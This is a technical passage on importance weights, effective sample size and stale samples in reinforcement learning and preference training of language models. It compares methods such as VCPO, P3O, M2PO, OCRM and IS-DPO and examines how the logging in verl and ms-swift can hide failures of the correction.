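Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), keeps the truncation at 8 and adds two components. The first lowers the learning rate $\eta$ when the ESS fraction of the batch, $\rho_{\text{off}}$, falls below its on-policy value, $\rho_{\text{on}}$:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}.$$

VCPO halves the learning rate if $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is 1 and the ESS fraction is 0.25. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for Adam-type optimizers that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. VCPO applies this rule to the ESS, which it computes from the weights before truncation. Since the ESS is never below 1, the learning rate for a batch of 512 never falls below about 4% of its normal value. If a batch happens to miss the largest weights, its ESS is inflated and the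 reduction is too small.

The second component is the variance-minimizing baseline $b^\star$ from the section on effective sample size. It depends on the length of every response's gradient, so using it normally requires a second pass through the network. Huang and colleagues avoid this by accumulating two sums, $G_R=\sum_i w_iR_ig_i$ and $G_S=\sum_i w_ig_i$, during one pass. They then compute $b^\star$ and form the gradient as $(G_R-b^\star G_S)/n$. In their measurements, a training step took 19% longer and used 14% more memory, an overhead they call negligible.

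The table compares VCPO with synchronous on-policy training of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Untrained | On-policy | VCPO | GPU-hours, on-policy | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.6% | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 40.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 5.3% | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The responses were up to 10 updates old on the first two tests and up to two updates old on the third. VCPO roughly matched the accuracy of on-policy training and used 31% to 60% less GPU time. The 60% reduction is partly due to a shorter run of 220 steps instead of 300, and the reduction per step on that task was 45%. Training remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old, but the speed gain leveled off at about 10 updates.

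Huang and colleagues tested other remedies on Qwen2-1.5B with responses up to 12 updates old. They truncated or masked token ratios, sequence weights and geometric means, with limits of 2 and 8. None of these variants reliably prevented collapse, and neither did GSPO. Masking by sequence weight dropped nearly every response, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. Using a more precise 16-bit number format only delayed collapse. VCPO stayed stable and matched on-policy training.

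This test combined staleness with engine mismatch. Huang and colleagues deliberately used A6000 graphics cards, on which numerical differences between the engines can be large enough to make even on-policy runs collapse. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how these methods would perform with 12 updates of staleness alone.

Two simpler remedies also fell short. A constant learning rate of one tenth the usual value improved stability on MATH but slowed learning and lowered final accuracy. On the grade-school problems, subtracting a small KL penalty from the reward did not prevent collapse, and it lowered the best accuracy reached.

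### The feedback loop of a stale sampler

Li and colleagues offer an explanation of why errors from staleness grow while those from engine mismatch stay about the same. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between the trainer's and the sampler's parameters after $k$ steps, $g_k$ the on-policy gradient, and $b_k$ the bias that remains after any correction. The next step adds the learning rate times the sum of the gradient and the bias. For small differences, the bias is proportional to $\Delta_k$, so $b_k\approx-M\Delta_k$ for some matrix $M$, and

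$$\Delta_{k+1}\approx\Delta_k-\eta M\Delta_k+\eta g_k.$$

In a direction where $M$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the existing difference by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda=-0.1$, the factor is 1.1, and the initial difference grows 45-fold after 40 steps. Copying the trainer's parameters to the sampler resets the difference to zero.

Tokens with negative advantages contribute to this growth. Once such a token has become less probable, an exact token ratio would reduce its weight, but an unweighted update keeps lowering its probability at full strength. In Li and colleagues' Countdown runs on Qwen3-0.6B, centering alone, without token weights, gave an average log ratio at step 20 of −0.66 for tokens with negative advantages and −0.37 for those with positive ones. With token ratios capped at 2, the two groups had similar averages.

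Two further measurements support the feedback explanation. When they halved the learning rate, the parameters followed the same path when plotted against the learning rate times the number of steps, as the equation predicts. The extra parameter movement under centering alone grew faster than linearly in all six fits, whereas a constant bias would make it grow linearly. They point out that the limit of stable training in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) also lies at a constant product of staleness and learning rate.

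The best correction depends on the source of the mismatch. For Qwen3-0.6B after 40 steps, the table gives the KL divergence from on-policy training as a multiple of the noise floor, the divergence between two independent on-policy runs. The share of test problems solved is in parentheses; on-policy training solved 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering alone | 0.80 (46.5%) | 31.7 (12.2%) | 28.1 (18.4%) |
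| Token ratio capped at 2 | 0.74 (43.2%) | 4.5 (20.9%) | 3.9 (27.1%) |
| Cap of 2 and centering | 1.1 (46.0%) | 2.1 (32.0%) | 2.6 (30.5%) |
| PPO | 14.3 (26.2%) | 699 (0.0%) | no run |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | no run | 1.9 (31.7%) | 2.2 (30.3%) |

The paper's own method, the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), uses centering for the engine part and PPO's clipping for the staleness part. With an 8-bit but up-to-date sampler, it reduces to centering alone.

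The denominator of PPO's probability ratio came from the trainer just before each batch, so clipping could not respond to the accumulated staleness. Without clipping, the same four updates per batch ended at 534 times the noise floor, closer to on-policy training than PPO did. With the 8-bit sampler, clipping reduced the divergence from 336 to 14.3 times the noise floor. An unweighted update with one step per batch had a similar divergence, 12.7 times the noise floor, so clipping removed the damage from the extra steps but not the bias from the engine.

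### Resynchronization at one half

Importance sampling with a cap of 2 failed completely on the larger Qwen3-1.7B. In this run, the ESS fraction of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11. The KL divergence from on-policy training was 1.4 times the noise floor at step 10, 23.8 times at step 20 and 152 times at step 30. Li and colleagues also place the departure from on-policy training at step 11, but they saved checkpoints only every five steps on this model, so the two events may have been a few steps apart.

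They then added a rule that the system copies the trainer's parameters to the sampler whenever the ESS fraction falls below one half. The table shows averages over three runs after 40 steps.

| Method on Qwen3-1.7B | KL divergence | Problems solved | Copies to the sampler | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 1.0 | 57.6% | 40 | 50.4 |
| Cap of 2 | 115 | 0.5% | 0 | 53.2 |
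| Cap of 2, resynchronized | 2.6 | 36.6% | 3.7 | 52.7 |
| DLC, resynchronized | 0.6 | 51.9% | 1 | 113.2 |

Resynchronization clearly helped, but it did not make the capped method safe, since one of its three runs still collapsed. DLC also needed resynchronization, because two of its three runs without it ended below the untrained model's 33.4%, even though their KL divergence looked normal. On-policy training was more accurate here, and it was also faster, since a copy took at most 1.5 seconds while DLC more than doubled the time per step. A real asynchronous system could still gain speed by generating and training at the same time.

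The resynchronization rule made little difference on Qwen3-8B. With one run per method, models trained with a cap of 2 solved 51.0% of the problems without resynchronization and 50.4% with it. The model trained with DLC solved 49.6%, and the one trained on-policy solved 55.3%. The VCPO model solved only 42.6%, but unlike the original method, this version computed the learning rate from truncated weights and used plain gradient descent, whereas the square-root rule is meant for Adam.

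In a more typical asynchronous setup, the sampler received new parameters after every step, and its tokens were at most four versions old. Qwen3-1.7B solved 52.9% of the problems when trained with the cap of 2, 55.9% with DLC and 56.8% with on-policy training. Another version of DLC postponed any response with an ESS fraction below one half and regenerated it with newer parameters. It postponed only 0.3% of the responses, and the trained model solved 55.3% of the problems. The one-half threshold therefore mattered most in the extreme case where the sampler stayed frozen for the whole run.

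### P3O for language models

Fakoor and colleagues adapted P3O to language models in 2026. The method computes the ESS fraction $e$ from the token ratios of each small group of responses that the processors handle together. The loss for a token with ratio $r$ is

$$-\min(r,e)\,A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\;+\;(1-e)\left(\log r+\frac1r-1\right),$$

where the code treats $\min(r,e)$ and $e$ as constants during differentiation. The first term is a policy gradient with truncated weights, and the second pulls the policy back toward the sampler. If all ratios are 1, then $e=1$ and the update is the same as GRPO's. If $e=0.8$, tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 50 receive weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, so no token loses its gradient completely.

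The cap limits only the first term. The gradient of the second term has a factor of $(1-e)(1-1/r)$, which grows without bound in magnitude as $r$ approaches zero. With $e=0.9$ and $r=0.01$, this factor has a magnitude of 9.9 and pushes the token's probability back up, while the weight in the first term is only 0.01. A single token that has become very improbable can therefore still dominate the update.

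The first experiment compared P3O with GRPO at three clipping ranges. Each run made one update per batch, so any ratio other than 1 came from engine mismatch. The table shows the average reward over the last five steps.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, range ±0.2 | 0.196 | 0.241 |
| GRPO, range ±0.4 | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| GRPO, range ±0.6 | 0.514 | 0.263 |
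| P3O | 0.510 | 0.263 |

Without any tuning, P3O came close to GRPO with the best range on both models. However, GRPO with the widest range beat P3O on all five outside mathematics tests, which had a limit of 16,384 tokens. The untrained model did better than every trained model, probably because training had limited responses to 1,024 tokens. On Qwen3-4B-Base, P3O scored between the best and worst GRPO settings on every test.

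P3O's clearest success came with an 8-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer on Qwen3-8B-Base. P3O and GRPO both reached a reward of about 0.55 at step 16. GRPO's reward was below 0.1 from step 27 onward, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 until step 35. On problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, GRPO's accuracy fell from 49.9% at step 15 to 2.9% at step 30, while P3O's rose from 47.8% to 52.9%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, neither method degraded, and GRPO finished slightly ahead.

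This comparison does not show that the ESS makes a better cap than a constant. GRPO had no separate correction for engine mismatch, and a simple cap of 2 handled an 8-bit sampler well in Li and colleagues' runs. The asynchronous run on grade-school problems, with responses up to 10 versions old, is a better test. In this run, GRPO had a separate correction capped at 5, and its clipping had no effect with one update per batch, so it was equivalent to CISPO with a cap of 5. GRPO was ahead for much of the middle of training, but P3O led at 22 of the last 23 steps and ended with a reward of 0.607, compared with 0.510 for GRPO. P3O's advantage could come from the cap, the pull toward the sampler, or both.

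Fakoor and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. P3O did not prevent a collapse when the sampler ran at a lower temperature.

### M2PO's limit on the log ratios

M2PO, short for Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization, removes the most extreme tokens from a batch until a summary of the token ratios falls below a limit. Despite the name, this summary is not the second moment in the formula for the ESS. In the documentation of the AReaL training library, Ma (2025), in *Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO)*, gives it as the average squared log ratio:

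$$\hat M_2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\log r_i)^2.$$

The recommended limit on $\hat M_2$ is 0.04. For normally distributed log ratios, this corresponds to an ESS fraction of about 0.96, so M2PO intervenes long before the ESS fraction reaches one half. $\hat M_2$ is also less sensitive than the ESS fraction to a single extreme ratio. In the first batch of 1,000 tokens from the section on PPO, one ratio is 50 and the rest are 1. The ESS fraction is 0.31, but $\hat M_2$ is 0.015, so M2PO would leave the batch unchanged. In the second batch, half the ratios are 1.25 and half are 0.75. The ESS fraction is 0.94, but $\hat M_2$ is 0.066, so M2PO would remove tokens.

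Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, report that M2PO matched on-policy training with data at least 256 updates old, on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It reduced the share of clipped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. They also describe, on their project page, runs with equally old data and no clipping. These runs at first outperformed clipped training and sometimes matched on-policy training, but later collapsed. So old responses still contained useful information, but good early results did not mean a run was stable.

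Other groups' results with M2PO varied widely. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes it as a strong baseline, 1.4 points behind its own method on Qwen3-8B-Base. In Huang and colleagues' test with responses up to 12 updates old, M2PO sometimes removed nearly all tokens, and training collapsed. In Li and colleagues' run on Qwen3-8B with a frozen sampler, the model trained with M2PO solved none of the problems. Huang and colleagues suspect that M2PO suits batches of equally old responses, while their own batches mixed ages. The learning rates, optimizers and hardware also differed, so a limit that works in one system may not work in others.

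*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) sets a target ESS for each group of responses. It makes the weights more equal when the ESS is low and leaves them nearly unchanged when it is high enough. One way to make weights more equal is to take the square root of each, which raises the ESS from 9 to 50 in the earlier batch with 63 weights of 1 and one of 30. The weighted average then describes a policy between the behavior policy and the current one, so raising the ESS again adds bias.

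### Token-level and sequence-level ESS

The sequence-level ESS falls much earlier than the token-level ESS, so the two need different thresholds. If the token ratios are independent and equally spread, the ESS fraction of the sequence weights in a very large batch is the token-level fraction raised to the power of the response length. For 377-token responses, the longest in Li and colleagues' runs, a sequence-level fraction of one half corresponds to a token-level fraction of 0.998. By the time the token-level fraction reaches one half, the sequence-level fraction is practically zero, even for 100-token responses.

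The earlier alarm suits VCPO, which multiplies gradients by the sequence weights. It would have been a false alarm for token-level training with Li and colleagues' 8-bit sampler, which stayed close to on-policy despite extreme sequence weights. The token-level ESS is also less noisy because a batch has far more tokens than responses. Huang and colleagues tracked only the sequence-level ESS and Li and colleagues only the token-level ESS, so neither study shows which would have given the more reliable warning on the same run.

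### Whether uneven weights cause the collapse

Huang and colleagues conclude that uneven weights make the gradient noisy, which causes the collapse. The order of events fits that explanation, but rapid policy drift could cause both the low ESS and the collapse, since it lowers the ESS and separately increases the bias of truncated weights. A lower learning rate helps under either explanation because it slows the drift. In the run with one tenth of the usual learning rate, the ESS stayed similar to its level under VCPO, so a healthy ESS can result from smaller steps.

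The best evidence for noise as a cause is a test that added only the new baseline to truncated importance sampling. The baseline improved both stability and accuracy on MATH-500. A constant baseline reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its expected value when the weights are exact, but with truncated weights it also changes the expected update, because the average of the weighted gradients $w_ig_i$ is no longer zero. The improvement could therefore come partly from a change in bias.

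*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* provides evidence that noise is not the general explanation. Runs with different random seeds had nearly identical training curves and all collapsed in the same batch of responses. If a few randomly sampled responses had caused the collapse, its timing should have varied. A systematic error, such as the one in Li and colleagues' feedback loop, fits this result better. However, GRPO does not use full sequence weights, so noise could still be the main problem in Huang and colleagues' runs.

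*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives a more specific diagnosis for GRPO with heavily reused data, tracing the failure to drift in the later parts of responses with negative advantages. It stabilizes training with a filter aimed at those parts, without using any batch-wide statistic. A direct test of the noise explanation would compare two runs with the same staleness and learning rate but different numbers of responses per batch, because a larger batch reduces the noise without changing the bias. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues made this comparison.

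## Importance weights on preference data and reward models

The reward model also depends on older data. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers fit it to human comparisons of responses from an earlier model. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike any in those comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

Importance weights on the policy-gradient samples do not correct the reward model's errors, because even exact weights give only the gradient of the predicted reward. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1 to a kind of confident but wrong answer that people would score 0, and that such answers have risen from 1% of responses to 30%. A weight of 30 correctly accounts for their new frequency, but the reward model still scores each of them 1. Training on fresh responses has the same problem, even though every weight is 1 and the ESS fraction is also 1.

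### The weight of a comparison

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply importance weights to the reward model's training data. They observe that a reward model of limited capacity cannot match people's preferences everywhere, so it fits best where it has comparisons. The parameters that best fit the first policy's responses therefore generally differ from those that best fit the current policy's responses, and collecting more comparisons from the first policy does not remove the difference.

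The argument depends on the model's limited capacity. If some setting of its parameters reproduced people's preferences on all responses, that setting would be the best fit for both policies, and weighting the comparisons would only add variance.

The behavior policy $\mu$ is here the fine-tuned model that wrote both responses before reinforcement learning. If people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the exact weight of the comparison is

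$$w(y^+,y^-)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\mu(y^+|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\mu(y^-|x)}.$$

The probability that a person prefers $y^+$ does not depend on which model wrote the two responses, so it cancels. The weight of a comparison is therefore the product of two sequence weights.

This product is much more variable than either factor. If the behavior policy wrote the two responses independently, the second moment of the product for a given prompt is the square of the second moment for one response. When all prompts have the same second moment, the ESS fraction of a very large dataset is squared too. In the log-normal example, where token log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.03, it falls from $e^{-0.0009T}$ to $e^{-0.0018T}$:

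| Tokens per response | ESS fraction, single responses | ESS fraction, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 4,000 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 0.000000015 |

If the drift varies between prompts, the ESS fraction for comparisons is lower than the square of the fraction for single responses. For example, if the weights have a second moment of 1 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, the ESS fraction is 0.40 for single responses and 0.12 for comparisons, while the square of 0.40 is 0.16. The product of the two responses' weights is also not the exact weight if developers choose the best and worst of several samples for each comparison, because the selection also depends on the other samples.

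Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that makes the cost of large weights explicit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted reward model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best possible loss by at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+C\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ the largest possible loss, $N$ the number of comparisons and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ a measure of the reward model's flexibility. They used 278,496 comparisons. At 95% confidence, the second term alone exceeds $C$ once $W$ is above about 190, and a comparison reaches that weight if each of its two responses has a weight of 14.

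### Flattened weights in practice

To limit the variance, Ackermann and colleagues replace the exact weight $w$ by

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad\eta=0.001.$$

The fraction inside the parentheses cannot exceed 10, so no comparison can have a weight above $10^{0.001} \approx 1.0023$. Suppose each response's log weight is normal and the KL divergence from the first policy is 30, which is within the range of the paper's plots. A comparison's log weight then has a variance of 120, and the ESS fraction of the exact weights is $e^{-120}$. With $\eta=0.001$, the ESS fraction is 0.9999, but the flattened weights are so close to equal that almost all of the correction is lost.

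They suggest that $\eta=0.001$ roughly amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, since their chatbot responses had 106 tokens. But the geometric mean would need $\eta=1/106$, which is about nine times larger.

The full method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), works in stages. After 100,000 training samples, it computes new weights and retrains the reward model on the old comparisons. It also resets PPO's baseline network and optimizer, and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the first one. The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judges in labeling the comparisons and scoring the final models. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

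| Task and model | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages. Retraining the reward model twice added about 19% to the running time.

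OCRM clearly beats ordinary training in these tests, but the weights probably contribute little. In a separate comparison on Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6% and two-stage OCRM reached 68.6%. Keeping the original reward model and moving only the reference point of the KL penalty gave 67.5%, or 7.9 points of the 9.0-point gain. The remaining 1.1 points could come from the weights, the reset or retraining itself. Retraining alone could help because the new reward model may have different errors from the one the policy learned to exploit.

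Retraining the reward model with equal weights would separate these explanations, but the experiments do not include such a run. They do include larger values of $\eta$, but with $\alpha=1$ the win rate showed no visible trend. It was 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for $\eta$ = 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. Even at 0.03, the ESS fraction in the normal example would be 0.90, so all of these settings are far from a full correction.

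Exact importance weights worked in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Retraining the reward model with these weights made it accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while PPO stagnated. The weights stay manageable in two dimensions, so the result supports the theory of reward-model drift but does not show that the same correction is feasible on text.

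### Direct preference optimization on old comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $w^+$ and $w^-$ be the current policy's probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, each divided by the reference model's probability. The loss for a comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log w^+-\beta\log w^-\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull toward the reference model. If the reference model wrote the responses, $w^+$ and $w^-$ are their sequence weights. Plain DPO still gives every comparison equal importance, however unlikely the current policy is to write either response.

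Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, made an early attempt to change this. Their method, Weighted Preference Optimization, multiplies the loss by a weight for each of the two responses:

$$\exp\left(\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2}\right).$$

The denominator is the average probability the current policy assigns to a token it samples. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.68, so the more likely token contributes a factor of 1.18 and the other a factor of 0.29. Dividing by this average keeps a response's weight from being low merely because the prompt allows many different answers. As in GSPO, length normalization keeps the weight from becoming extreme.

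WPO's weight leaves out the behavior policy's probability, so it is not an importance weight. This makes WPO practical for much of the public preference data, which comes from models such as GPT-4 and does not include their token probabilities.

Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.6% after DPO and 24.4% after WPO. Llama 3 8B's was 28.2% after DPO and 33.8% after WPO. Each figure is an average of five runs. Without the denominator in WPO's weights, Mistral's win rate was 22.0%. Weighting preference pairs by only the rejected response worked about as well as weighting by both responses, but weighting by only the preferred response usually did worse than plain DPO. This resembles the finding from reinforcement learning that stale data is especially harmful when the update lowers a response's probability.

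Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weights would be a valid correction only if the behavior policy gave all responses the same probability. They still describe WPO as a consistent improvement on DPO, although it beat DPO in only three of six settings in their own results.

### Importance-sampled direct alignment

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use the full product of sequence weights with a cap $\epsilon$:

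$$-\min\big(w^+w^-,\,\epsilon\big)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\log w^+-\beta\log w^-\big).$$

Their printed formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the text describes an upper limit. They aim to restore DPO's implicit KL penalty. When $w^+$ and $w^-$ are close, the loss contains a term proportional to $(\log w^+-\log w^-)^2$. The gradient of this term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence for responses from the current policy, but generally not for old responses. In an example with four possible actions and a small $\beta$, the two directions could be opposed, and exact weights realigned them.

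The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, trained on summaries, again with a gold reward model as the judge. With the weakest penalty, $\beta=0.01$, most earlier methods performed best after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version, IS-DPO, kept improving or stayed level. The best cap was $\log\epsilon=1$, which limits the weight of a comparison to about 2.7. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO scored 6.3%, DPO 5.8% and another regularized method 6.9%.

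Some of these tests may use the wrong denominator for the importance weights. Zhou and colleagues note that one of the training sets, UltraFeedback, contains responses from many other models. Dividing by the probabilities of a fine-tuned Llama model therefore does not give the true importance weight.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the average ratio fell during training, so fewer and fewer samples drove the updates. They consider this useful because it acts like early stopping. It is also a warning, since an average far below 1 suggests that the dataset no longer contains the responses the current policy typically writes. The policy stopped drifting at a KL divergence of about 30, the square of the 5.5 in their plots. If that estimate is accurate, the exact weights for single responses have an ESS fraction of at most $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. Capping the weights at 2.7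 hides this concentration but does not restore the missing responses.

### Stale samples with a learned reward model

The studies above correct for old comparisons. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead kept the reward model fixed and trained the policy on responses from older versions of itself. They generated $N$ batches of 512 responses with one version of the policy and then made $N$ updates, so the last batch was $N-1$ updates old when it was used. They trained Pythia 410M to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model of the same size, and judged the results with a larger gold model.

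PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose from 1 to 64, though the difference between 1 and 2 was small. For every $N$, win rate plotted against drift from the initial model followed roughly the same curve. Staleness therefore slowed PPO's progress without changing how much drift a given win rate required.

Tolerance to stale data depended on the training objective. PPO did best on fresh data, but both it and RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, lost much of their performance on old data. Online DPO, which samples two responses, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss, tolerated staleness best. It was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at $N=64$, even though its loss contains no importance weight for the stale sampler. A method that also sampled two responses but only imitated the better one was not robust, so Online DPO's robustness is likelier to come from contrasting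 good and bad responses than from the extra sample.

Training was more robust to older data with a larger policy but not with a larger reward model, although the larger reward model let the policy reach the same win rate with less drift from the initial model. This supports treating reward-model error and stale sampling as separate problems, since improving the reward model reduced its error but not the harm from stale samples.

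In a fully asynchronous test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained as a chatbot with online DPO on slightly old responses. It won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same as with synchronous training, and the training took 38% less time. A short delay can be harmless in preference training, but this result does not extend to the much older data in the summarization tests.

Later work mostly uses other rewards. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) included preference tuning alongside mathematics and automated searches for harmful outputs, but the 2026 follow-ups focus on reasoning. *GAC* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed completely with responses 32 updates old, while its own method remained stable. With responses 16 updates old, the GAC method scored 53.7% on seven reasoning tests with Qwen3-8B, against 53.8% for synchronous training. *Where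 Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that admitting older responses slowed early learning in mathematics, most clearly at a limit of eight updates. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or exceeded GRPO on mathematics and code with an off-policy method. A programmatic checker does not become less accurate as the policy changes, so these results cannot reveal reward-model drift.

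### Measurements and logs

The main results of the preference studies include win rates and KL divergences but no ESS or tail index. Zhou and colleagues plot the distribution of WPO's weights, but for responses sampled from the policy itself, so the plot does not show how the weights are distributed over the training comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues plot the average ratio. Noukhovitch and colleagues measure drift by how improbable the trained model's summaries are under the initial model. Huang and colleagues measure ESS, but in mathematics, reasoning and tool use.

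To compute exact importance weights, developers must save the behavior policy's log-probability for every token of both responses when they collect the comparisons, along with the sampling temperature and any restriction to the most probable tokens. These settings can differ between stages. For example, Ackermann and colleagues sampled their comparisons at a temperature of 1.0 but their PPO responses at 0.7. If the data comes from an outside model that returns no probabilities, developers cannot compute the exact weights later.

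With these records, scoring a fixed set of comparisons under each new checkpoint gives the log weight of every pair. The average weight, the ESS fraction, the largest share and k-hat should be calculated from these values before any capping or flattening. It is useful to report them for both single responses and pairs, because response weights with an acceptable ESS can become too uneven when multiplied to form pair weights. Grouping the pairs by length would show whether a few long responses dominate.

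Measuring the reward model's accuracy requires new comparisons between responses from the current policy, because even a complete log of importance weights does not show whether the reward model is right. People or a trusted judge label each comparison, and the reward model predicts the labels. With 400 comparisons, the measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large decline but not a small one.

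## Failures that the monitors do not show

Saving every token's probability helps only if the statistics computed from those probabilities change when something goes wrong. Several common statistics stay normal when a few weights dominate the batch, when the saved probabilities are wrong, or when the batch lacks the responses that the current policy writes.

### What verl and ms-swift log

The training libraries verl and ms-swift both compare the training engine's probability of each token with the sampler's. If $r$ is the token ratio, $w$ the weight used in the correction and a bar denotes an average over the batch, their main readings are

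$$\mathrm{KL}=\overline{-\log r},\qquad k_3=\overline{r-1-\log r},\qquad \chi^2_{\text{token}}=\overline{r^2}-1,\qquad \text{ESS fraction}=\frac{1}{\overline{(w/\bar w)^2}}.$$

The second reading, $k_3$, has the same expected value as the KL divergence but is never negative.

The *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025) in verl caps the weights before it calculates the ESS. It also calculates the mean, the standard deviation and, for token weights, the maximum from the capped values. In the library's guide, Li describes the token maximum as a value from before the cap, but the code takes it after the cap.

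| Reading in verl | Computed from | Limit in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| ESS fraction | capped weights | below 0.3 |
| Average weight | capped weights | below 0.5 or above 2 |
| Standard deviation of the weights | capped weights | above 1 |
| Largest weight | capped token weights, or uncapped sequence weights | none |
| Share of weights above the cap | uncapped weights | none |
| KL | uncapped token ratios | above 0.1 in absolute value |
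| Token chi-square | uncapped token ratios | above 1 |
| Sequence chi-square | uncapped products of token ratios | 1, in a sample plot |

The limits come from sample code that prints warnings. Li reports that validating the library's preset configurations took tens of thousands of GPU-hours, but gives no tests of the limits, so the limits are conventions.

Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, the corresponding page for ms-swift, lists the same token-level formulas, the average weight, and the share of samples that the library truncated or masked. It gives no suggested limits and does not state whether the ESS is calculated before or after applying the cap, which is 2 by default. verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)*, the documentation of a sister project for image generators, labels the logged mean, maximum and minimum as post-clipping values, even though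 that project never applies the weights to the loss.

The readings also depend on which policies the code compares. When verl uses the trainer's probabilities from before the updates on a batch as PPO's anchor, it computes the ESS by comparing that anchor with the sampler, so the ESS does not reflect any updates on the current batch. verl can recalculate the KL and chi-square readings with the current policy during those updates, but the function that does this does not recalculate the ESS.

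### Effective sample size after truncation

In the earlier batch with 63 weights of 1 and one of 30, a cap of 2 raises the ESS from about 9 to 63. With sequence weights, verl would log an ESS fraction of 0.99 and an average weight of 1.02. The sequence chi-square, which is computed without the cap, would be 14.

The cap also makes some of the suggested alarms impossible to trigger. If no weight exceeds $C$, then $w^2\le Cw$ for every sample, and so

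$$\text{ESS fraction}=\frac{\bar w^2}{\overline{w^2}}\ge\frac{\bar w}{C}.$$

At the default cap of 2, the ESS fraction cannot fall below about one half when the average capped weight is near 1. It can reach the limit of 0.3 only if that average is below 0.6. The alarms on the standard deviation and average of the capped weights can never go off at this cap, because numbers between 0 and 2 have a standard deviation of at most 1 and an average of at most 2.

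For sequence weights, the correction fails over a range of response lengths without triggering any alarm based on capped weights. The table uses the earlier log-normal example, where token log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.03, with a very large batch and a cap of 2.

| Tokens per response | ESS fraction before the cap | ESS fraction after the cap | Average capped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
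| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 | 0.067 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

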